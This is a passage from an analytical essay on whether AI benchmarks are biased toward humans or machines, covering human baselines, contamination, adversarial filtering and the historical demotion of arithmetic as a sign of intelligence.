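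They also object to both earlier definitions. They think Chollet contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". This dispute is mostly about the word "general", since he agrees that people are specialised. Against Legg and Hutter, they argue that a system with finite energy cannot do well on infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task would approach zero. That follows only if the system divides its energy equally. It could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on without running out. The universal measure's weights shrink in much the same way, so a system could neglect the tasks at the far end of the list with almost no effect on its score.

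Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important they can do and to acquire useful skills that people lack. They would judge it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but drops his restriction to the human range, so learning to do something no person can do would count. The word "important" serves the same purpose as the weights in Hernández-Orallo's formula, and somebody has to decide what it covers. When the Army paid for ENIAC, for example, it would have ranked arithmetic near the top.

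## The opposite charge: tests favour machines

Other critics think benchmarks favour machines. They complain that benchmarks mostly set short written tasks that a program can grade, and that the answers are often close to material a language model has already read. Such tests leave out most physical work, most dealings with other people, and jobs that last for weeks. These critics would say that testers avoid the peaks in Moravec's flooded landscape, which represent the abilities machines are furthest from matching.

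### What "general" benchmarks contain

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite collection of tasks can stand for all of language or vision. They compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but after walking through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

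One of their two main cases is the language suite GLUE. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals, from which they kept eight or nine tasks. By Raji and colleagues' count, two tasks concern single sentences, two involve judging whether sentences are alike in meaning, and four involve judging whether one statement follows from another. All are in English. Understanding a speaker also requires knowledge of the world and a sense of what the speaker has in mind, which written tasks alone cannot test thoroughly. Yet when Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed the human baseline on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

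*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what is typical than two cases can. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which gives a point only for an answer identical to the one on file. Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for grading an attempt to comfort a friend.

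At least 27% of the benchmarks took some of their material from easily available datasets, and 12.3% used only such datasets. But 55.2% chose at least some items to cover a defined range of tasks. Raji and colleagues' phrase "samples of convenience" therefore fits a large minority of benchmarks.

The review is weaker evidence that the field neglects physical work. It considered only benchmarks for language models and excluded any that needed sound or video, so it would have missed most tests for robots. Its coverage also ended before many tests of longer jobs appeared. A later survey of the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025 found twelve for strategic planning, all published that year.

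### The people behind "superhuman" scores

A machine can also look better than people because the human baseline is too low. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced how the human scores were obtained on SuperGLUE and other tests of natural language understanding (NLU). At the time, the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. If its baselines are accepted, the weak form of the original charge, that people lead on most tasks, was false for this suite. The table shows how four of the human scores were obtained.

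| Task | People | Best system | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 89.0 | 92.4 | Majority vote of five workers on 100 questions |
| MultiRC: questions about several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | Majority vote of four people, pay unknown |
| ReCoRD: reading with common sense | 91.7 | 96.4 | 2,257 online workers, paid about $3.60 an hour |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 80.0 | 77.7 | Average over four sets of 100 items |

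The 100 BoolQ questions were only 3% of the test that the machines took. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points. The machine's lead was 3.4 points, so the choice of questions alone could account for it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on ReCoRD.

The method of combining people's answers also matters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. Voting helps real people less because they get the same ambiguous questions wrong, but it still means comparing the machine with a group rather than one person. So not all the flaws in these baselines favour machines. On WiC, the organisers averaged people's scores instead, and a vote might have widened people's lead.

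Some answer keys were also wrong. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the MultiRC key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader will lose a mark on this question, whereas a model trained on similar items may have learned accidental patterns in the key.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that machines had superhuman language ability, but add that nobody had shown people to be better either. They do accept machines' early advantages, saying that machines beat people fairly easily at simple procedural tasks like arithmetic and at tasks that demand extreme amounts of memory.

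Wei, Paskov and colleagues make the complaint more general in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), which offers researchers a checklist for reporting human baselines. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, applied their framework to 113 baselines and found shortcomings in the methods. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with people.

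Researchers still disagree about which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the machine. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning experiments, uses 24 experts instead. The experts were each paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The baseline is the best of at least two attempts at each task. If two experts each have an even chance of solving a problem, the better attempt succeeds 75% of the time. A machine that succeeds 60% of the time would beat either expert on average but fall short of the baseline.

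### A benchmark's name and the ability it measures

In 2024 the journal *Nature* said in a headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The article relied on a Stanford University report, which found that AI systems nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability itself.

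A model may have seen the test questions during training, or enough similar ones to answer by analogy. It may also use a shortcut. One system classified photographs of skin cancers successfully, but it relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, which was more likely in photographs of malignant growths. Finally, a high score may predict success outside the test for a person but not for a machine.

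Mitchell's objection hardly applies to a calculator, because success on a thousand random sums is excellent evidence that it will get the next one right. Machines' early lead in arithmetic is therefore better established than many of their later leads in language, although it covers a much narrower ability.

### Questions whose answers are in print

Some benchmarks deliberately test recall of published material. MMLU, a widely used test covering many school and university subjects, was designed to measure the knowledge that models encounter in their training text. A person taking the same test has read far less, so the test favours machines.

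The questions may also be in the training text. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. The new questions may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. In a more extreme case from Declerck and colleagues, an older model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Neither result shows how much newer models depend on recall.

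Mathematics exams favour language models because the easy numbers meant to help students also spare the models long calculations they might get wrong. Many benchmarks reuse questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which students sit without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on these questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. For example, a rectangle measuring 9 by 40 has a diagonal of exactly 41, while one measuring 8.7 by 41.3 has a diagonal of about 42.206. Both problems need Pythagoras' theorem, but the second involves harder arithmetic.

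GSM8K is a set of school word problems meant to measure reasoning. Its creators worried that arithmetic errors would obscure that reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest that the test itself let the model submit an expression, such as 748 × 369, for the scoring software to work out. In this case, keeping arithmetic out of the score helps the machine, the opposite of what the original charge would predict.

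### What developers and test authors gain

A company announcing a new model wants high scores, but a researcher publishing a new benchmark usually wants today's models to do badly, because a test they already pass will attract little interest. GLUE's creators, for instance, discarded some proposals for "insufficient headroom", meaning that machines had too little room to improve. Fodor argues that once a test is popular, developers fit their models to it because higher scores bring papers, citations and press attention.

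In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks advertised in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer each, and 36 were made at least partly by the developer whose model was being tested. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

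Developers can mislead readers by reporting only their best results, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a new model improves on nine benchmarks by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 points. The average gain is 5 points, but if the developer announces only the three largest gains, the average will appear to be 8.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mainly as "narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their data fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because they could not see which results developers left out. A developer might also be the only one using a benchmark because its product is unusual. They have more direct evidence that a benchmark's quality matters little. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last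 Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the report.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends the competitive use of public tests. Machine-learning researchers put test questions on the internet and competed over them for years, although statisticians would keep such questions locked away. It concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", citing the deep learning revolution of the 2010s. If this is right, a contest can identify better methods even when its scores exaggerate how machines compare with people.

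None of the fifteen most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' ranking is a test of exact arithmetic or speed, although ten include some mathematics. Arithmetic tests would be easy to make, because a program can produce and grade any number of long multiplications, and random numbers make the answers nearly impossible to memorise. The omission is more likely due to incentives. A developer would gain little from a perfect score that a pocket calculator could match, and a failure without tools would be bad publicity. A researcher could publish a test that models fail without tools, but readers might reply that the models should use a calculator.

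### How both charges can hold

An exam can favour machines by rewarding recall and still give them no credit for speed or exact calculation. The two charges can also be true of different suites. Machines led on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, but people led on all nine tasks in XTREME, which tests whether language skills carry over from one language to others. Whether machines appear to have overtaken people in language therefore depends on which suite one looks at.

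Both charges can be true of the same suite. In Moravec's picture, a suite that omits both arithmetic and physical work samples only the land near the waterline and leaves out the lowlands and the peaks. If each of these three areas contained ten skills, machines might lead on all ten in the lowlands, six near the waterline and none on the peaks.

| Skills in the suite | Share on which machines lead |
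|---|---|
| Waterline only | 60% |
| Waterline and lowlands | 80% |
| Waterline and peaks | 30% |
| All three | 53% |

Critics can fairly say that the first suite understates machines' abilities by omitting arithmetic and overstates them by omitting physical work. In this example the two omissions nearly cancel out, but only because the two areas contain the same number of skills.

A test can also reward speed without listing it among the skills it measures. Fodor describes RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments in which people and models could submit trial solutions and see their scores. The models could quickly try many slightly different versions, while people had little time to use the feedback before the eight-hour limit. Part of a machine's score on such a test reflects speed, although the result is presented as research skill.

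### Scoring people and machines together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to making victory over people the goal. Researchers conventionally consider a problem solved, they write, when a machine working alone beats the human baseline. They argue that this encourages developers to build replacements for workers and gives them little reason to build a system that asks a useful question or admits that it is unsure. They would instead measure how much better people do with a machine than without one. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed similar tests, which they call "centaur evaluations", in *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025).

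This approach can give a machine credit for arithmetic without settling whether arithmetic is a sign of intelligence. Suppose a clerk sets up the right sum for 90% of written problems but works out only 40% of those long sums correctly by hand, and so solves 36% of the problems alone. A calculator alone solves none, because it cannot read them. Together they solve 90%, so the calculator adds 54 percentage points to the clerk's score.

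Real teams don't always gain so much. Kulveit and colleagues cite one study in which people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence better than either did alone, but they also cite research showing that an AI teammate often reduces communication and trust. In another study they cite, making the AI more accurate on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found its mistakes harder to predict.

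The obvious objection to testing people and machines together is cost, since every test needs participants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using cheap machine-only tests for screening, simulated users for the next stage, and real participants mainly for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little of the tiredness and bias of real ones. They also want to keep machine-only tests because a team's score doesn't show what the machine can do by itself. A score of 90% could come from a clerk using a calculator or from a machine that does all the work.

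## Did arithmetic stop counting as intelligence because machines could do it?

Disagreement about the charge is over three questions: whether people changed their idea of intelligence once machines could calculate, how designers select tests, and how much the results would change if tests gave credit for arithmetic, speed and memory. If machines changed the idea, arithmetic should have been highly regarded until about 1945 and less so soon afterwards. The historical evidence suggests that it lost much of its standing more than a century earlier.

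### Calculation before computers

In *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994), the historian Lorraine Daston describes how some eighteenth-century philosophers, such as Condillac, treated reasoning as a kind of calculation. Admirers took a child's gift for mental arithmetic as an early sign of mathematical genius. By the middle of the nineteenth century, calculation had become work for people who did not need to understand it, and people were more likely to see a calculating prodigy as a curiosity who might be dull at everything else.

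Daston connects this change with a French project of the 1790s. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the revolutionary government, and he borrowed the division of labour from Adam Smith's account of pin-making. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, skilled calculators turned these into starting values and instructions, and a much larger group of workers only added and subtracted.

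The method of differences made this possible. Here it is for the formula *n*² + *n* + 41.

| *n* | Value | Increase on the value before | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The last column is always 2. To get the next value, a worker adds 2 to 8 to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. The worker never has to square anything or even see the formula. Logarithms don't follow such a simple rule, but over a short stretch of the table a longer formula of the same type comes close enough. The skilled calculators then supplied new starting values for the next stretch.

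Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines, reported in 1832 that nine tenths of the workers in the largest group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. If he was right, accurate calculation on this project did not depend on wider understanding and may even have suffered from it. But Babbage was writing a generation after the project, which took place in another country, and the story suited him because he wanted to build a machine to do these workers' job.

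People's pride in the face of machines cannot explain why arithmetic lost standing in the 1790s, because de Prony's workers were people. Machines may have lowered its standing further later on. Blaise Pascal had built an adding machine in the 1640s, and many offices used such machines by the end of the nineteenth century. But arithmetic was already clerical work when ENIAC arrived.

Sceptics had also stated their position before anyone built a general-purpose computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Babbage never completed the engine, so Lovelace was not raising the standard in response to its success.

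### Arithmetic in intelligence tests for people

Psychologists continued to treat arithmetic as a sign of intelligence in people long after machines could do it. The American psychologist David Wechsler published his first intelligence test for adults in 1939, six years before ENIAC ran its first programs. It included mental arithmetic, digit span and a timed task in which people copied the symbol matched to each digit in a row.

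The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, published in 2008, still tested arithmetic, memory and speed. Four of the ten subtests that made up its overall score tested skills close to the ones machines mastered first: arithmetic, digit span and two timed tasks with symbols.

The fifth edition, from 2024, keeps the arithmetic subtest but no longer counts it towards the overall score. This is weak evidence that arithmetic lost standing because of machines, since the overall score still includes a digit-ordering task and a timed coding task, and machines are just as far ahead on those. The subtest's design suggests a more ordinary reason. An examiner reads out word problems, which people solve in their heads against the clock, so a low score may be due to poor comprehension, memory or calculation.

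The Wechsler tests are evidence against the claim that arithmetic stopped counting as intelligence altogether. But they do not show whether people judged machines by a fair standard, because a skill can be evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine.

### Giant brains and fast arithmetic

When electronic computers first appeared, the public often reacted by considering machines more intelligent, rather than by deciding that arithmetic didn't require intelligence. Newspapers called the computers "electronic brains" and "giant brains". Berkeley used "giant brains" in the title of his 1949 book, which opens with an argument that machines can think.

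He wrote that nobody could observe a living human brain in enough detail to see what thinking was, so he defined it by behaviour and gave three examples. People who add 12 and 8 are thinking, and if a dog or a horse could add numbers and report the answers, "we would certainly say that the animal could think". A traveller who reads a signpost at a fork and picks a road is also thinking, as is someone who finds 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo.

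Berkeley then matched each example with a machine. An ordinary ten-column adding machine could add 1,378,917,766 and 2,355,799,867 much faster than a person. A computer built at Bell Laboratories could follow one process if a number was bigger than 3 and another if it was smaller. The same computer could store the map as a list of city blocks with their streets and house numbers, and search the list for the address. Berkeley concluded, "A machine, therefore, can think."

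Berkeley did not call an adding machine a brain unless it could also move information from one part to another by itself and flexibly control the order of its operations. He admitted that he often wrote about the machines as if they were alive, using "memory" instead of "capacity to store information", because it made the subject vivid. But the argument about addition does not depend on this language.

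It does depend on which of three claims a reader is most willing to give up, since they cannot all be true:

1. Anything that adds is thinking.
2. Some machines add.
3. No machine thinks.

Berkeley gave up the third claim. Someone who is certain that a desk adding machine doesn't think can use the same reasoning to give up the first. That person may not be moving the standard, since they may never have meant the first claim to cover machines. In 1930 almost everyone who said that adding takes thought would have had people in mind.

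Berkeley's account of the brain gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. In his account, people store the fact that 2 and 3 make 5 and look it up by a route that nobody then understood. The brain has no little wheel that turns three steps from 2 to 5. Millière and Rathkopf's warning against dismissing an unfamiliar method still applies, because a machine that gets every sum right by turning wheels does add. But one can accept that it adds and still deny that adding this way requires thought.

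The physicist Douglas Hartree took roughly this view. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* of London objecting to the term "electronic brain", which he thought credited the machines with abilities they did not have. People had to do the thinking beforehand, when they decided what instructions to give. But Hartree made little effort to reserve thinking for humans. In a 1949 passage that Turing quotes, he wrote that whether people could build a machine that would think for itself was a stimulating question, and said only that existing and planned machines did not seem to have this property.

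Paul Armer, who accused others of raising the standard for intelligence above whatever machines could do, admitted a share of the blame. He and his colleagues had hurried to say that computers only did fast arithmetic. His admission is the best direct evidence that specialists played down what computers had achieved. The specialists were relying on the low standing that arithmetic already had, because "only" would have made no sense to listeners who regarded arithmetic as a high form of intelligence.

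C. Dianne Martin's *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993) examines early press coverage of computers and surveys of public attitudes. Martin argues that exaggerated reports and talk of brains encouraged people to see computers as awesome thinking machines. On this account, some of the later disenchantment corrected a mistaken belief about computers. A reader who believed in 1946 that ENIAC could think might well have changed their mind after learning what it did, without changing their idea of thinking.

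### Experiments on what people value in themselves

Psychologists have since tested whether news about machines changes what people value. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford University, who drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including doing computations, remembering things and using logic, and the other ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

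They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. As expected, the respondents saw a small gap on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones. Surprisingly, they rated humans as more capable on all twenty, even "doing computations". They may have understood the phrase broadly. But people who do not believe that machines have overtaken them at computation have no reason to protect their pride by devaluing it.

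In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article. Half read about an "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. They did not give lower ratings to the shared ones, although the researchers had predicted this.

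With about 400 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It would therefore probably have detected a large fall in the shared attributes as a group, but could have missed a small one. It might also have missed a fall in computation alone, because computation was only one of the ten attributes averaged.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies, including the first survey, with 5,111 participants in total. In the later studies, they checked whether the effect came from treating a non-human thing as human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted to find. They also found that merely mentioning AI's progress produced the effect.

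In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin compare their result with the history of arithmetic, saying that hand-held calculators made "mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence". This is almost exactly the claim at issue here, but they give no evidence for it. Their own experiments suggest the opposite, since people who read about AI's advances did not give lower ratings to the attributes that humans share with AI.

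The participants also rated how essential attributes are to being human, whereas the charge concerns intelligence. Most people would call love essential to being human but not a sign of intelligence, and someone might raise its rating after reading about AI without changing their opinion of who is intelligent. The experiments provide little evidence about researchers who design tests, either. The participants had no test to design, and they gave their ratings shortly after reading an article or a brief mention of AI. A designer already knows the field, may spend months choosing tasks, and has to consider cost, grading and publication. Finding out how designers respond would require studying them directly, for instance by showing some of them a machine's latest results and comparing the tasks they choose with those chosen by colleagues who haven't seen the results.

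*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020) had earlier found a similar pattern across a set of studies. A program's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. After thinking about such contests, people put more value on other attributes, such as emotional responsiveness. Xu, Li and colleagues point out in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) that these earlier studies also found no change in the importance of the threatened attributes.

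Xu and colleagues did find a change when they asked about agency, the capacity to think and act. In three experiments, 920 Chinese participants rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The table gives the average ratings. The gaps for the second and third experiments were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

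| What participants read | People in the experiment | Average ratings | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots have high agency, or low agency | 240, including 80 who read nothing | 4.65 and 5.20 | 0.59 |
| The same two texts | 350 | 4.85 and 5.27 | 0.48 |
| Robots' agency is like humans', or fundamentally different | 330 | 4.63 and 4.84 | 0.23 |

The 80 people who read nothing averaged 5.01, so praise for robots seems to have lowered ratings compared with reading no text, not just compared with reading the text that belittled robots. The high-agency text gave ChatGPT as an example, and the low-agency text mentioned the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

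These results come closest to showing that people devalue a skill because machines have it. But they are hard to interpret because the scale compares humans with robots. A participant who reads about ChatGPT and decides that planning is important for robots too will answer closer to the middle of the scale, even if they think it is just as important for humans as before. The average in every group stayed above the midpoint of 4, so on average people still thought these abilities were more essential for humans than for robots.

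Xu and colleagues explain the fall as a defence against a threat to human distinctiveness. In the second experiment, they measured this threat with questions such as whether robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Reading about capable robots raised the sense of threat by about one point out of seven. But the threat accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.42-point fall in the importance of agency, or about a fifth. The rest could come from the way the scale works or something the researchers did not measure.

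They also suggest why the earlier studies found no fall in ratings. Those studies used attributes such as computation and detecting sounds, which people have long regarded as shared with machines, so the ratings may have been low before participants read an article. If so, an experiment in the 2020s could not detect a loss of standing that happened generations ago. This explanation is reasonable, but it defends the charge only by making the experiments irrelevant to arithmetic. Low initial ratings are just as consistent with the demotion that Daston describes.

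Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about their minds before and after showing them what language models could do. According to pilyoung's blog summary of the same title, 133 people rated their own capacity to think and feel more highly after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions, but rated the human mind as less unique.

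We would not expect people determined to keep humans special at any cost to make that concession. The participants' higher ratings of their own minds do look defensive, though. The same people also answered twice, so the first round of questions may have affected their second answers. The finding can be reconciled with Santoro and Monin's, because an attribute may become less unique to humans while remaining just as essential to being human.

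### The calculator in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves arithmetic out more openly. It ranks systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Its top level, "superhuman", includes systems that outperform every human at a narrow task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish. Calculator software also outperforms every human at its task, but the paper puts it on the bottom level, "No AI".

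Performance cannot explain the difference. The classification relies on an earlier decision about which software counts as AI, and a critic could fairly ask for the basis for that decision. Most people would probably answer that a calculator follows a fixed procedure that its makers fully understood. But that is a matter of degree. Deep Blue also searched for moves by a procedure that engineers wrote, and the classification puts it just below the top level.

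Deep Blue also counts against the simplest form of the AI effect, the claim that researchers always withdraw the label "AI" once a machine succeeds. Researchers still call Deep Blue an AI system, despite its success at chess in 1997. They don't apply the label to the calculator, whose task had already become routine work for clerks before computers existed.

### Redefinition or learning

People may lower their opinion of a skill because they do not want to share it with machines, or because they have learned that it takes less intelligence than they thought. In the second case, what they mean by intelligence need not change.

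Two observers can have the same idea of intelligence but disagree about whether arithmetic is evidence of it. Suppose an observer in 1800 hears that something unseen can add long numbers correctly. The observer thinks that 90% of intelligent beings could learn to do this, but only 1% of unintelligent things could. The news multiplies by 90 the odds that the unseen thing is intelligent. An observer in 2000 knows about calculators. If 90% of the unintelligent things that might be answering can add long numbers too, the same news multiplies the odds by 1, so it is not evidence of intelligence.

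The second observer can also keep using arithmetic to assess people. This would explain why Wechsler's successors kept tasks with numbers while AI researchers dropped them, even if neither group was biased.

De Prony's workshop is the best historical evidence that people learned that arithmetic takes little intelligence, rather than redefining intelligence to exclude it. Arithmetic lost standing when organisers found that they could break it into steps for people who knew little mathematics, and those people didn't threaten human pride. The evidence for redefinition is mainly Armer's admission and Xu and colleagues' results, neither of which shows that arithmetic had a high standing and lost it. Pride may have made people quicker to say "only arithmetic", but it probably didn't cause arithmetic's low standing.

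An experiment could better distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would choose an unfamiliar skill that seems to require intelligence. They would tell some participants that a machine had mastered it, and others that untrained workers had mastered it by following a short list of rules. Half of each group would also see the rules. If people are protecting their pride, the skill should lose standing as a sign of intelligence mainly when a machine has it. If they are learning from the rules, it should lose about as much standing whether a machine or a worker follows them.

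Xu and colleagues' third experiment was a small step in this direction. All the participants read about robots' progress. Some then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, while others read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency lower. This favours the defensive explanation, although the gap was small and the scale has the same problem as before. The experiment also concerned planning and thought, which people still rate highly and which nobody has reduced to simple sums.

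## How test items and tasks are selected, and what selection does to scores

Designers could still be filling tests with whatever people do better, even if arithmetic lost its standing for other reasons. This is easier to check than a change in attitudes, because designers often publish their rules for choosing questions and tasks. Some of these rules would make people score much higher than an equally able machine.

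### Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions. People answer 80% of them correctly, and so does a language model, A. Their errors are independent, so people do equally well on the questions A misses and the ones it gets right. The designer wants a harder test, so she keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A now scores 0%, while people still score 80%.

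She may then throw out the 40 questions that people also missed, perhaps because they seem badly worded. On the remaining 160, people score 100% and A scores 0%, though both scored the same on the original thousand. She could just as easily have kept the 200 questions that people missed, in which case A would have scored 80% and people 0%.

Researchers call her first step adversarial filtering. They use it because it takes little effort to turn a test that models have mastered into one they fail. How well the next model does depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as A. Suppose a new model, B, also gets 800 of the original questions right.

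| Errors that B shares with A | B's score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 0% |
| 120 | 40% |
| 40 (independent errors) | 80% |
| None | 100% |

If B's errors are independent of A's, the best machine score rises from 0% to 80%, even though B is no better than A. Filtering can therefore exaggerate both the human lead when a test appears and the machines' progress soon afterwards.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". For example, suppose a 1,000-question test is filtered to keep only the questions that model A missed. Model B scores 80% on the full test, and if its errors are independent of A's, it also scores 80% on the filtered test. Model C scores only 70% on the full test, but it correctly answers every question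 A missed, so it scores 100% on the filtered test and ranks above B.

### What filtering did to eighteen models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing tests. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the model is given a pair of sentences and has to label the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither, so guessing would score about a third. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

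The researchers used each model in turn to filter the test. They partly trained the model on the task and recorded the numbers it used internally to represent each question. They then trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until there was little left to remove. Finally, they tested all 18 models, trained separately, on each filtered version.

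On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the version filtered using the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. The models evidently shared many errors, since a model with independent errors would have kept its original score. The drop was smaller on the common-sense tests.

Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on a test it had helped to filter, and none rose. The rest of the ranking also became unstable. All scores on the filtered MNLI test were between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model up or down.

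The results also suggest that the example of the thousand questions overstates how well people would do on a filtered test. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the majority answer was counted as correct. The stronger the filtering model, the less these people had agreed on the questions that remained. A person marked against the majority would therefore score lower on the filtered test too, though the drop would probably be smaller than the filtering model's. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

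A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong can raise the share of mislabelled questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model knows the true answer to 90% of both the sound and the faulty questions. It misses 95 of the 950 sound questions and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, provided its answers never match the faulty key. The filtered test has 145 questions, and more than a third are faulty, compared with 5% at the start. If the model knows 98% of the answers, only 69 questions remain and nearly three quarters of them are faulty, so a person who knew every answer would score 28%.

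Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can remove whole skills that a task requires, if the filtering model already has them. A test of reading bank statements, for example, might lose every question that needs only a date or a short sum. This objection is close to the charge against benchmarks in general. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep the full range of questions and make tests larger and more reliable.

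That requires many more questions as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in twenty, as does going from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting the smaller change takes a hundred times as many questions. The usual formula for comparing two independent percentages gives about twelve times as many.

### Tasks on which people still lead

SuperGLUE, the suite of language tasks, shows designers leaving out whole tasks because of how well a machine did. In 2019 its organisers, who included Bowman, invited researchers to submit tasks. Bowman and Dahl report that the organisers had to exclude the large majority from the leaderboard, because a language model called BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human workers. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did badly enough to leave clear room for progress. (Declerck and colleagues' count of ten includes two diagnostic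 tests.)

This account, from one of the people responsible, matches the strong form of the charge. Such selection could greatly affect the comparison. If the organisers had excluded 24 of 32 submissions on these grounds, the full collection would have shown BERT level with or ahead of humans on three quarters of the tasks, while the published suite showed it behind on every task it included.

Their reason, though, was a lack of headroom, which on language tasks is almost impossible to separate from humans losing their lead. People write the answer key, so the level of agreement among people is a reasonable estimate of the highest score worth having, and a machine that reaches it has little room to improve. By 2021, models had reached that level on all eight SuperGLUE tasks, and Bowman and Dahl considered the benchmark effectively saturated.

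Arithmetic is different because the right answer does not depend on what people think. If a person gets 4 of 20 long multiplications right, a machine can still score anywhere up to 20. A designer who dropped multiplication as soon as a model got 5 right would lose a useful test, and the obvious explanation would be that the designer wanted to protect the human lead.

The ARC benchmarks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

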